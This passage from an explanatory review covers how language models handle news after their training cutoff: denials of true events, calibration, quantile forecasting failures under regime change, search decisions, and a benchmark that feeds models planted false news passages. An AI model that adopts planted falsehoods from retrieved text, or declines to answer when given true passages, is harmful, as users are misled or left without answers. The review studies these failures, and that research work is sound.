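LiveFact is better evidence than the Maduro anecdotes because it covers hundreds of events and gives every model the same evidence. It also makes caution easier by offering "ambiguous" as one of three answers. The labels don't show how sure a model was, so a hesitant "fake" counts the same as a confident one.

### Claims with nothing in memory to check them against

In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, whose training data ends in October 2023, about 20 events or topics in later news. It reported no reliable knowledge of eight, including the collapse of Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge in March 2024. GPT-4o then wrote 800 false claims about those eight. GPT-4o-mini judged each claim, rated its confidence from 1 to 5 and chose a description of what its judgment relied on.

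The model reported having no reliable basis for judging 398 claims, and its average confidence on these was 2.31. For another 370, it reported that general knowledge was enough to reject the claim, and its average confidence was 4.36. For example, it can reject a story about the World Economic Forum implanting microchips without any information about the 2024 meeting. It reported no reliable basis for only 17% of claims about that meeting, compared with 55–63% of claims about the bridge collapse, the Paris Olympics and two other subjects.

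A well-calibrated model should show lower confidence on claims with no basis. But GPT-4o-mini reported both its confidence and its basis, and a model that has just chosen "no basis" may give a low number just to match that answer. All 800 claims were also false, so they can't show whether a model denies true events.

The main experiment added 40 true claims about the same events and asked GPT-4o-mini to rate how believable each claim was, from 1 to 7. The ratings averaged 4.03 for true claims and 3.75 for false claims for which it had no basis. Both averages are near the midpoint of the scale, which is about right for a model that can't tell the claims apart. ChatGPT, by contrast, flatly denied the raid on Caracas. The ratings measure GPT-4o-mini's own confidence only indirectly, though, because it gave them while playing various American survey respondents.

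The instructions also affected how much the model doubted true news. Asking whether each claim was accurate "to the best of your knowledge" slightly lowered the ratings for both true and false claims. A description of common persuasion tactics worked better with a reminder that persuasive wording doesn't make a claim false. The average rating rose to 4.69 for true claims and fell to 3.03 for false ones with no basis.

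Without the reminder, the same description lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's average rating for true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 and left its rating for false claims with no basis at 4.38. Warning a model about misinformation can therefore make it rate true news lower without making it better at spotting false news. The answers about Maduro, which blamed misinformation, would fit this pattern, but nobody outside the companies knows what instructions those chatbots had.

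The improvement from the full briefing may not carry over to real hoaxes. GPT-4o wrote all the false claims, and the researchers compiled the true ones from news outlets and official sources, so the briefing may have helped the model recognize a difference in style. It would be less useful against a false report written in the plain style of a news agency.

### Denying news that isn't new

Some models also reject true stories when the cutoff can't be the reason. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) tested four models on genuine articles from a dataset published in 2020, years before the models' training ended. The models had to label each article "real" or "fake" without access to search. GPT-5.2 called 20.9% of 1,421 entertainment stories fake, and 12.1% of 379 stories on subjects such as politics and crime. DeepSeek-V3.2's figures were 17.5% and 7.4%. Claude Opus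 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made very few such errors.

These rates are a useful baseline because a model that rejects 15% of true stories about last week might also reject 12% of old ones.

Lai also examined 85 of these errors by DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2. In 35 of them, the model's explanation treated a claim about someone's private life as impossible to verify. That is a reason for low confidence, but the model answered "fake". The lack of a "can't tell" option probably contributed.

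Lai reran the same prompt on the 249 entertainment stories that DeepSeek-V3.2 had wrongly rejected, and the model changed its answer on 94 of them, even though the setting that controls randomness was at zero both times. Single chatbot replies, like those about Maduro, are therefore weak evidence of how the same system usually answers.

### Subjects that become important after training

Relevance shifts can also lead to denials. If an obscure provincial official becomes prime minister after the training cutoff, a question that uses her new title contradicts what the model learned about who holds the office. The model might deny that she is prime minister, as ChatGPT denied the raid, or accept her new title and give unreliable answers about her past.

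A model's failure to remember a fact about an obscure person is weak evidence that the fact is false, whatever the date. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a politician once served on a city council, and the model doesn't remember her doing so. If she is famous and the model would remember 98% of such facts, the probability that she served falls to 2%. If she is obscure and the model would remember only 10%, it falls to 47%. A model that answers "no" with equal confidence in both cases is badly overconfident about the obscure politician. In Chen and colleagues' birth-date test, confidence was also less reliable for obscure people.

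Project 2025, one of the news topics that Guo and colleagues used, may be a real example. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, began the project in 2022 to prepare policies and staff for a future president. That was before GPT-4o-mini's training data ended, but the project became far better known during the 2024 election campaign. GPT-4o-mini dated the project to after its own training cutoff, recalled no specific facts about it and gave the lowest possible confidence.

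If the cause was a lack of earlier text, the model's low confidence was a good response to a relevance shift. But the "2025" in the project's name may have misled the model about the date. The researchers also grouped the project with the restructuring of the US government, which may have made the topic look more recent. Asking about the project's founding without using its name would help separate these explanations.

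### Facts that change without warning

An outdated fact poses a different problem, because the model has learned an answer that used to be right. For example, ornithologists regularly revise their lists of bird species, and after they split one species into two, a model can keep giving the old species count for that group. Nothing in the user's question would suggest that the count had changed.

In an example with higher stakes, Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per deciliter in factory workers calls for intervention. The EU had adopted that value as a limit in February 2024, about four months after the researchers estimate the model's knowledge ends. The model relied on older American standards that allow more lead, without warning that its information might be out of date.

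A European limit doesn't replace an American one, so the answer depends on where the factory is as well as on the date. A careful answer would have mentioned both. This is also a single anecdote, and measuring how often models give outdated advice with high confidence would require many questions about revised rules, along with similar questions about unchanged ones.

For facts like these, confidence should decline even when nothing in the question suggests a change. If a model is 98% sure what a rule was at its cutoff, and rules of that kind last ten years on average, the probability that the rule still holds *t* years later is roughly

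$$0.98 \times e^{-t/10}$$

Confidence in a rule should be about 80% after two years and 59% after five, assuming the rule is equally likely to change in any year. For a state capital, which might last a thousand years, confidence should barely fall. These figures roughly quantify the distinction Dhingra and colleagues drew between Alaska's capital and its governor.

To make this adjustment, a model needs the date and a rough estimate of how often such rules change, but not the new rule itself. It could also look up the current limit, although Pęzik and colleagues warn that a model with a search tool may not detect that the question depends on the date.

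## How well do models forecast crises and rapid change?

In most tests so far, a model chooses between "yes" and "no" or among a few options. In a crisis, people mostly need forecasts of quantities, such as how many patients a hospital will have in ten weeks. A model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions can still forecast these quantities badly.

Base rates can mislead when conditions change. If house prices in a city rose in 59 of the past 60 months, a fall next month looks very unlikely, but that base rate comes from the boom and is useless once the boom ends. Forecasters call it a regime change when the rules that produced the past data stop applying.

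Growth can also compound, which turns small errors into large ones. If 1,000 weekly cases double every seven days, they reach about 1 million a week after ten weeks, compared with about 430,000 if they double every eight days. A few extreme outcomes can be hundreds of times larger than the rest, so they can account for most of a forecaster's total error.

*Falsifiable Compositional Reasoning in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) gives a formal account of why success on past data may not survive a regime change. It treats an outcome *y* as a mixture of recurring patterns *m*, plus noise:

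$$y = C_e(m_1, \dots, m_K) + \varepsilon$$

*C<sub>e</sub>* is the way the patterns combine in regime *e*. When the regime changes, the way they combine can change even if each pattern stays within its usual range. For example, after a large power station closes, demand and wind power might both stay at familiar levels but affect the electricity price differently. A backtest on the old regime can't distinguish a forecaster who understands how the patterns combine from one whose method only fitted the old data.

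### Forecasting a range of outcomes

A quantile forecast gives several values, each with a stated chance that the outcome will be lower. For example, the outcome should be below the 90th percentile, or p90, nine times in ten. Researchers score each value with the pinball loss. For a quantile with probability *τ*, forecast value *q* and outcome *y*, it is

$$L_\tau(q,y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

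For a 90th-percentile forecast, the penalty per case is nine times as large when the forecast is too low as when it is too high.

Suppose a health department asks two forecasters whether an outbreak will cause more than 1,000 cases a week, and it turns out to cause 2,000.

| | Cautious forecaster | Aggressive forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Median (p50) | 900 | 3,000 |
| p90 | 3,000 | 50,000 |
| Probability of more than 1,000 cases | 45% | 80% |
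| Brier score on that question | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Pinball loss at p90 | 100 | 4,800 |

The aggressive forecaster does much better on the yes-or-no question and much worse on the upper tail. Raising its 90th-percentile forecast to 5 million would increase that forecast's pinball loss to about 500,000 but leave the Brier score at 0.04.

A high p90 isn't necessarily a mistake, though. If one outbreak in ten reaches 50,000 cases and the others reach 2,000, both forecasters have the same total p90 loss over ten outbreaks. The cautious value has the lower loss if large outbreaks are rarer than one in ten, and the aggressive value does if they are more common.

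The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, covers the whole forecast. If *F(z)* is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most *z*, then

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int \bigl(F(z) - \mathbf{1}[z \ge y]\bigr)^2\,dz$$

where the term in bold is 1 when *z* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score added up over every possible threshold. Lower is better, and the score has the same units as the outcome, so a forecast that is too high by a million cases can outweigh hundreds of good ones.

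### More capable models, worse forecasts

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, used CRPS to compare 29 models from seven developers, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. They measured capability with an index that combines many benchmark results, then calculated its rank correlation with forecasting performance. The correlation is +1 if more capable models always forecast better and −1 if they always forecast worse.

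Their first test used Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which AI players build competing empires. The researchers stopped each game partway through, gave the models a long report on its state, and asked for five quantiles of future quantities such as an empire's treasury. A program generated the games, so no model could have memorized the outcomes. More capable models forecast better at the shortest of seven horizons, with a correlation of +0.67, but worse at the longest, with a correlation of −0.42.

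The sign of the correlation depended on whether a quantity could collapse. Treasury, territory, population and number of cities often fall in these games, and all four had negative correlations at the longest horizon. The number of technologies, which can't fall, and the overall score, which is protected from sustained decline, had positive correlations. Only the treasury result was statistically significant by itself.

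To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues simulated epidemics with the SIR model, which divides a population of size *N* into susceptible people (*S*), infected people (*I*) and recovered people (*R*). The number of new infections each day is

$$\text{new infections} = \beta\,\frac{S\,I}{N}$$

where *β* is the transmission rate. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so infections grow exponentially. At some point between day 70 and day 149, a public-health intervention cuts *β* by 30–70%. The language models saw only the first 60 days, as unlabeled numbers, and forecast up to 210 days ahead. More capable models did worse, with a correlation of −0.62.

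In a control series that grew in a straight line before a similar sudden drop, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.61. (An appendix gives +0.52 for a control of this kind and elsewhere describes the result as null, but no version of the result is negative.) When the drop was permanent, the correlation was +0.70. A crash alone therefore doesn't produce the effect, which seems to require faster-than-linear growth followed by a break in the trend.

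The researchers next used real data, again without labels.

| Data | Horizon | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in 60 countries | 30–210 days | −0.54 | −0.78 to −0.19 |
| House prices in 19 US metropolitan areas | 36 months | −0.67 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
| 12 episodes of hyperinflation | 12–48 months | −0.59 | −0.82 to −0.25 |
| Measles, 1,339 state seasons | 2 weeks | +0.64 | +0.33 to +0.85 |
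| Measles, 1,339 state seasons | 16 weeks | −0.42 | −0.70 to −0.03 |

Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation episodes because the growth trend broke in each, so the results can't show how often models would fail in ordinary use, when nobody knows whether a trend will break. The measles test is fairer because it includes every season from 1928 to 1962 that had adequate data, mild or severe. Influenza grows less explosively, and neither of two influenza datasets showed a significant effect.

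The decline came mainly from the upper estimates. On the four game quantities that often fall, the correlation for the 90th-percentile estimates dropped from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest, while the correlation for the 10th-percentile estimates stayed near zero. More capable models detected the growth and raised their upper estimates, which were far above the outcome when the growth stopped.

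The game result persists when the set of models changes. Many of the 28 models in that analysis are close relatives, but keeping only one from each release family strengthened the correlation to between −0.55 and −0.68, depending on which one was kept. Among OpenAI's ten models, the correlation was −0.80 on the quantities that often fall. The measles result depends more on which models are included. Removing three Mistral models, which had some of the best scores, weakened the correlation to −0.20, which could easily be chance.

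### Size and post-training in Llama 3.1

Models from different developers differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to show why capability matters, so Merrill and colleagues compared four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. These were the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models, each before and after post-training. Each version continued the same 100 epidemic and 100 linear series ten times. The table gives CRPS at 210 days. The trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest 10% of scores.

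| Model version | Epidemics, trimmed mean | Epidemics, median | Linear series, trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, before post-training | 3,100 | 190 | 6.0 |
| 70B, after post-training | 1.1 million | 230 | 7.3 |
| 405B, before post-training | 67,000 | 680 | 5.8 |
| 405B, after post-training | 3.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 23,000 | 5.8 |

The simulated populations had at most a million people, so an error of 3.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> infections a day is absurd, and the medians are more informative. Post-training barely changed the smaller model's median score but made the larger model's about 34 times worse. It increased the error at least tenfold on 41% of epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. At 16 days, it didn't increase any of either model's errors tenfold, so the problem grew with the forecast horizon.

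This is good evidence that size and post-training each contribute in this family. It doesn't show which part of post-training is responsible, because Meta combines human feedback, instruction tuning and safety work. A bare list of numbers is an unusual input for a model tuned for chat, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the tuned 405B model handled linear series as well as the untuned one.

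### Overconfidence or large errors?

Merrill and colleagues describe the more capable models as more confident that growth will continue, but their own calibration figures complicate this description. In the strategy game, the models' 90th-percentile estimates were above the outcome only 61% of the time at the longest horizon, averaged over all models and the four quantities that often fall. For measles at 16 weeks, the figure was only 21%. Both figures should be 90%, so the models were generally overconfident, and on measles their upper estimates were usually too low.

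More capable models came closer to 90% in both cases and gave wider ranges. By this measure they were less overconfident than weaker models, even though their CRPS was worse. This can happen because calibration counts only how often an estimate is too low, while CRPS also measures how far off it is. A model that raises its p90 can cover more of the severe outbreaks but still get a worse CRPS if the estimate is then much too high for the others.

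A hospital that would rather have empty beds than turn patients away might reasonably choose a model that gives a higher p90, but an estimate with no plausible limit is useless for planning.

These errors barely show up in yes-or-no scores. On the game's yes-or-no questions, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.45. The researchers also turned the quantile forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts of whether each outcome would exceed the median of actual outcomes. More capable models did better by Brier score (a correlation of +0.50) but worse by CRPS (−0.51), although both scores came from the same forecasts.

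On measles, the Brier score favored more capable models at all nine thresholds the researchers tried. CRPS adds up the Brier score over all thresholds, but it can rank the models differently because it covers a wider range. The highest of the nine thresholds was the level that 90% of actual outcomes fell below, while CRPS continues to the top of the forecast range, far above any actual outcome. Many forecasting benchmarks, including Nel's KalshiBench, use only yes-or-no scores and wouldn't detect the problem.

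Extended reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Among 11 models that reasoned by default, the correlation in the strategy game was −0.56, although that could be chance with so few models. Turning on extended reasoning for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 hardly changed their long-range measles scores.

### Knowing what the numbers mean

Unlabeled numbers may seem an unfair test, because a series that grows by the same percentage every day could be an epidemic or a savings account, and continued growth is a sensible forecast for the savings account. Merrill and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with labels. Naming the country and start date reversed the COVID-19 correlation, from −0.49 to +0.39. Labels also eliminated the effect for house prices and weakened it for measles and the simulated epidemics. A vaguer warning that the trend "may or may not continue"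 didn't help on COVID-19 or hyperinflation.

Naming the country and period didn't improve the models' hyperinflation forecasts, even though four models correctly described the economic crisis in 46 of 48 cases when asked directly. In one forecast for Brazil in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform could stabilize prices but still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) found a similar gap between recalling facts and using them. The paper first confirmed that models could recall certain historical facts, but their performance on chronology problems about those facts fell quickly as the problems became more complex.

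The labeled tests are also backtests on events the models could have read about. The measles data ends in the early 1960s, the housing forecasts stop at the end of 2008, and the hyperinflation episodes also long predate every model's cutoff. The paper gives no dates for the COVID-19 series. Any waves from 2020 and early 2021 came before the September 2021 cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model tested, and later waves could have been new only to the older models.

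None of the real episodes was new to the leading models. The label on the COVID-19 data may have improved their forecasts because they understand epidemics or because they remember when a country's wave peaked. More capable models would probably remember more, which could explain why the label helped them most. Only the simulated epidemics and the strategy game involve outcomes that no model could have seen. They are strong evidence about regime change, but they don't compare confidence before and after a cutoff.

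### Testing models as a crisis unfolds

Testing a model on events after its training cutoff prevents it from recalling the outcomes, but the test period may not include a crisis. *Leakage-Aware Benchmarking of LLM Forecasting* (2026) examined 36 monthly investment decisions by a language model between 2023 and 2026. In about four fifths of the decisions that the researchers could classify, the model's rule favored "value" stocks, which are cheap relative to the company's assets. It usually did so when markets were calm and short-term interest rates were above long-term ones. Those conditions were so common in the period that the paper warns against treating the results as evidence of general skill. The problem is worse for the newest models, which have only a few months of post-cutoff data.

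*Regime-aware financial volatility forecasting via in-context learning* (2026) tried to help a language model adapt its forecasts of volatility, or how much prices move, when markets change. The researchers found that the model's forecasting ability depended on the state of the market, or regime. Their method estimates the current regime and adds worked examples from similar periods to the prompt, without changing the model's weights. It could substantially outperform standard statistical methods, but there was a trade-off between adapting to a new regime and keeping the average error low. The method also depends on recognizing the regime, and it would lack good examples if no past period resembled the current market.

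The boundary between regimes can be unclear even in hindsight. *EpiEvolve* (2026) tested language-model agents that forecast trends in COVID-19 hospitalizations as new data arrived, using lessons saved from earlier forecasts. It lists unclear regime boundaries among its limitations and notes that classifying a trend isn't a full epidemic forecast. A model could correctly predict that hospitalizations will rise without usefully estimating how many beds a city needs.

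### Forecasting AI progress

AI progress is a current example of rapid growth, and nobody yet knows when or whether the trend will break. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports that AI systems now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that forecasts of AI itself have been too low year after year. He writes that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize.

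OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, in September. On November 20, the day after Alexander's article appeared, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Independent mathematicians verified it with several proof checkers the next day.

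A 5% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90 when the event happens, which is close to the worst possible score. But a single miss can't show that the forecasters were miscalibrated, and the Riemann proof doesn't count as a second miss because the question had already been settled in September. The miss is still some evidence that a forecaster who gave the event a 50% chance understood the situation better than those who gave it 5%, since the first forecast assigned ten times the probability to what happened.

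Earlier forecasts about mathematics were similarly low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a survey from December 2024 in which the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. A year later, in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, or help substantially, by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is about 6% a year:

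$$1 - 0.4^{1/15} \approx 0.06$$

So the 5% forecast for 2026 was close to what the experts' longer-term view implied. Their errors in several forecasts seem to come at least partly from one mistake about the pace of progress.

The exact wording of a forecasting question also matters. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. The question requires the AI to work independently and the solution to be published in a peer-reviewed journal, so Alpöge's work with Claude might not qualify.

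Forecasts of other measures of AI have a more mixed record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares forecasts from a large survey with results at the end of 2025. Todd compares later forecasts with results up to October 2026. In the table, FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems, OSWorld tests computer use, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming.

| Measure and date | Forecast | Result |
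|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% (survey median) | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% (survey median) | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion a year (superforecasters) | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |

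Todd made the 32% forecast after August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of the panel. Yet the median respondent in the earlier survey had expected 40% a year sooner, and was almost exactly right. The two groups were different and the scores may not be fully comparable, but the contrast suggests that forecasters don't all share the same bias.

Some people also expected too much AI progress. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the group's forecasters, who generally expect fast progress, did well overall in the 2025 survey but predicted faster progress than occurred on their worst questions. According to Todd, AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and most forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

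Alexander reports that some experts see no problem with forecasts of AI progress. Their view is statistically reasonable, because scores in mathematics, programming and computer use all depend on the same underlying advances, so a dozen low forecasts may reflect a single surprise. But an Open Philanthropy analysis of an older Metaculus tournament with cash prizes also found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, so the tendency to guess low isn't confined to the past two years. On the other hand, Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* credits 352 experts surveyed in 2016 with having foreseen the AI revolution. The record suggests that forecasters tend to underestimate progress on benchmarks, but it is too short, and its results too closely related, to show how far they should raise their estimates.

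Some of the error may come from habits that work well on ordinary questions. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) suggests that short-term forecasters learn to expect slow change, which can mislead them over longer periods. Todd blames a failure to appreciate exponential growth, in which a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. An AI forecaster that relies on memory may have a further disadvantage, because its information about AI capabilities ends at its training cutoff. Capabilities can change a lot after that, as when FrontierMath scores more than doubled in the nine months to September 2026.

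Extrapolating exponential trends has worked well for AI capabilities but produced enormous errors on epidemics. It may work less well for AI's wider effects. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that forecasters who took such trends seriously did well on technical progress but much worse on politics, geopolitics and culture.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks that people are raising their forecasts too quickly. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will match or exceed top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. It bases this forecast partly on how AI has sped up research at Anthropic. Tadepalli argues that this speed-up is evidence only about automating AI research, and that computing power for experiments may have caused much of it. Progress in other fields could depend on data that is slow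 to collect. If so, the trend in AI research could continue while the broader forecast proves much too high.

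## Does giving a model current information correct its confidence?

A model that can search the news can use information from after its training cutoff, but searching helps only if the system decides to search, finds a page with useful information, and accepts that information if it is true. If the question is about the future, the model also has to change its probability by the right amount. In the Daily Oracle tests, supplying news articles made some models more accurate and others less accurate, but the tests did not record the models' confidence.

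### Deciding to search

Live search uses computing power and slows the reply, so chatbots don't search for every question. According to CJR, automated systems determine which questions need a search, and the companies don't disclose how those systems work. ChatGPT's denial of the raid on Caracas probably began when its system failed to trigger a search.

In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) measured these decisions in five commercial models with 400 multiple-choice questions, each of which included "not enough information" as an option. Half of the questions were about details from news articles published on November 17 and 18, 2025, after the models' training cutoffs as far as the researchers knew. The other half were about widely known facts, and every model answered at least 98% of those correctly from memory.

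GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90–92% of the news questions and 1% of the familiar ones. Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions, even though it was right on 38 of the 39 it searched for. On the 152 it didn't search for, it chose "not enough information" 90 times. A model with low confidence should decline to guess, as it did in those cases, but it didn't use the tool that could have supplied the answer. It may have searched so little partly because its instructions told it to search only for current information or obscure facts. GPT-5 mini never received that instruction because of a mistake in the researchers' code.

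The wording of a question also affected whether models searched. GPT-5 mini searched for 98% of news questions that contained a time cue such as "2025" or "recent", and 82% of those without one. For Mistral Small, the rates were 34% with a cue and 2% without. Searching that looks like awareness of missing knowledge is therefore partly a response to wording. This could be a problem after a relevance shift, since a question about a new prime minister's early career may contain no time cue.

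Searching can also do harm when no page has the answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) examines questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing details, and warns that irrelevant search results can make a model less likely to decline to answer.

### Finding the right page

Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, tested four models on 288 questions such as who currently runs a company. The latest version of the paper reports tests from August 2026. Every answer had changed since the models' training, so a model that didn't search was bound to be wrong. The published percentages imply roughly these outcomes for GPT-5-mini:

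| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Did not search | 36 |
| Searched with a poor query | 25 |
| Used a good query but got outdated or inadequate pages | 25 |
| Found the right information but didn't use it | 6 |
| Answered correctly | 196 |

Almost all the errors happened before the model had the right information. The more capable GPT-5 was only slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini (71% compared with 68%). Changing the search method helped much more. Kale wrote a simple program that always ran a Google search and gave the model a summary of the top two results, which raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy to 88% and GPT-5's to 91%.

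### Accepting what the page says

Even the right search can return a false page. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tests how models handle false pages with 3,629 questions about news events, 1,827 from before the models' cutoffs and 1,802 from after. A language model wrote three news-style passages for each question. One supports the correct answer, another supports a planted false answer, and the third doesn't contain the answer.

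The baseline prompt warned models that the passage could be wrong and told them to give the answer they considered correct if the passage contradicted their own knowledge. A second prompt, "Verify", told them to check the passage before answering. The table shows how often each model adopted the planted answer after reading the false passage.

| Model | Before cutoff, baseline | After cutoff, baseline | Before cutoff, Verify | After cutoff, Verify |
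|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 92.0% | 74.8% | 91.2% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 80.5% | 87.0% | 94.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 93.4% | 86.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 88.8% | 86.8% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 94.1% | 91.6% | 94.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | 71.6% | not tested | 60.9% |

With the baseline prompt, every model tested on both periods accepted more false answers about later events than about earlier ones. To reject a plausible falsehood, a model needs knowledge that contradicts it. Without a passage, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 78% of the questions about earlier events but only 4.6% of those about later ones.

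The earlier questions show that missing knowledge matters even when the date is the same. GPT-5.1 adopted the planted answer on 33% of the earlier questions it could answer from memory and on 76% of those it couldn't. The difference between 76% and 92% may come from partial knowledge. For example, a model that can't name the winner of an election might still recognize that the planted winner wasn't a candidate.

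In Lai and Huang's tests, GPT-5.1 accepted false passages about events after its cutoff roughly as readily as true ones. It gave the correct answer 87% of the time when the passage supported that answer. Accepting an unfamiliar claim can be reasonable, since most news reports are true and these passages named no source for the model to doubt. But a single unsourced report justifies only moderate confidence, and Lai and Huang didn't record how confident the model was.

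The evidence of a problem is clearer when the passages don't contain the answer. In that case, GPT-5.1 declined to answer only 60% of the later questions and answered the other 40% with little to support it.

### Why asking for verification can backfire

Under the Verify prompt, models had to check whether the passage was relevant, consistent and sufficient. A well-written falsehood can pass all of these checks. They also had to use the passage as the main basis for their answer, which weakened the protection from their own knowledge.

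For example, Lai and Huang asked o4-mini whom Joe Biden nominated as health secretary in December 2020. It correctly answered Xavier Becerra both without a passage and with the false passage and the baseline prompt. With the Verify prompt, it switched to the passage's false answer, Julián Castro.

Verify also made models reject true information. GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages about earlier events fell from 92% to 63%, almost entirely because it declined to answer more often. For later events, Verify made some models accept fewer false answers, but mostly because they declined to answer. In the 247 cases where Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped accepting a planted answer, it declined to answer 243 times and answered correctly four times.

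To separate the effects of the prompt's two parts, the researchers used 902 of the later questions and told models to give the passage priority without checking it. o4-mini adopted 97% of the planted answers, up from 82%. It adopted 96% with Verify, which also asked it to check the passage. Giving the passage priority therefore seems to cause most of the harm, although the prompts also differed in other ways.

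Another prompt warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told models to trust their own knowledge first. It restored 83% to 99% of the correct answers about earlier events that Verify had replaced with false ones, depending on the model. But on the 902 questions about later events, o4-mini still accepted 75% of the planted answers. This instruction can't help much when a model has no knowledge of the event.

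### Changing a forecast by the right amount

A model given current information can read who won yesterday's election, but it still has to forecast who will win next year's. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2026) tested how models change their forecasts of unresolved events when they receive news. Its benchmark, EvolveCast, contains 1,613 pairs of questions and news items, based on 203 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

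The researchers treated each substantial comment from a Metaculus user as a sign that new information had appeared. They searched the preceding week's news for the article closest in meaning to the comment. Each model rated the event's likelihood from 1 to 10 with and without the article's headline. The researchers compared the change in the model's forecast with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast over the same period.

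In the table, direction agreement is the share of cases in which the model's and the crowd's forecasts both rose, both fell or both stayed the same. The update error is the mean squared difference between the change in the model's forecast and the change in the crowd's. The last column shows how much the squared distance between the two forecasts grew after the news. The "reasoning" versions had extra training based on DeepSeek R1.

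| Model | Direction agreement | Update error | Growth in distance from crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 24% | 0.0262 | 0.0238 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 25% | 0.0258 | 0.0232 |
| Qwen 7B | 26% | 0.0256 | 0.0231 |
| Qwen 7B, reasoning | 35% | 0.0232 | 0.0210 |
| Llama 8B | 22% | 0.0267 | 0.0244 |
| Llama 8B, reasoning | 34% | 0.0237 | 0.0214 |

These results are poor, since choosing at random among up, down and still would agree with the crowd a third of the time, and every model was further from the crowd after the news than before it. Measuring confidence from token probabilities gave similar results. With all the earlier headlines supplied as well as the latest one, the 7B reasoning model's direction agreement fell from 35% to 32%. Showing the models the crowd's own forecast didn't help either.

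Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models change their forecasts too little. Their figures show more clearly that the changes were wrong than that they were too small, because the update error penalizes changes that are too large as well as those that are too small. Jhang (2026) points out in *Hearsay or Fact?* that the main text of Yuan and colleagues' paper doesn't directly compare the size of the models' changes with the size of the crowd's. The score of a model that never changed its forecast would also help.

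The growth in distance adds little evidence of its own, because it depends mostly on the update error. If *p*<sub>0</sub> and *h*<sub>0</sub> are the model's and the crowd's forecasts before the news, and Δ*p* and Δ*h* are their changes, then

$$\text{growth in distance} = \text{update error} + 2 \times \text{mean}\bigl[(p_0-h_0)(\Delta p-\Delta h)\bigr]$$

The last term is only between −0.002 and −0.003 for every model in the table, so the two columns are almost the same.

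A simpler version of the test gives better evidence of caution. The researchers asked the reasoning models directly whether the news should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it unchanged. The two larger models strongly favored "unchanged", and the 8B model's agreement with the crowd rose to nearly 49%. These models seem better at judging the direction of a change than at turning it into a number.

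The models tested in EvolveCast have only 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and are much weaker than current leading models. The crowd is also an imperfect standard, because it can be wrong and its members may have read whole articles while the models saw only headlines. A smaller change than the crowd's could therefore sometimes be the better response. A scale from 1 to 10 is also too coarse for a model to report that its forecast rose from 52% to 55%.

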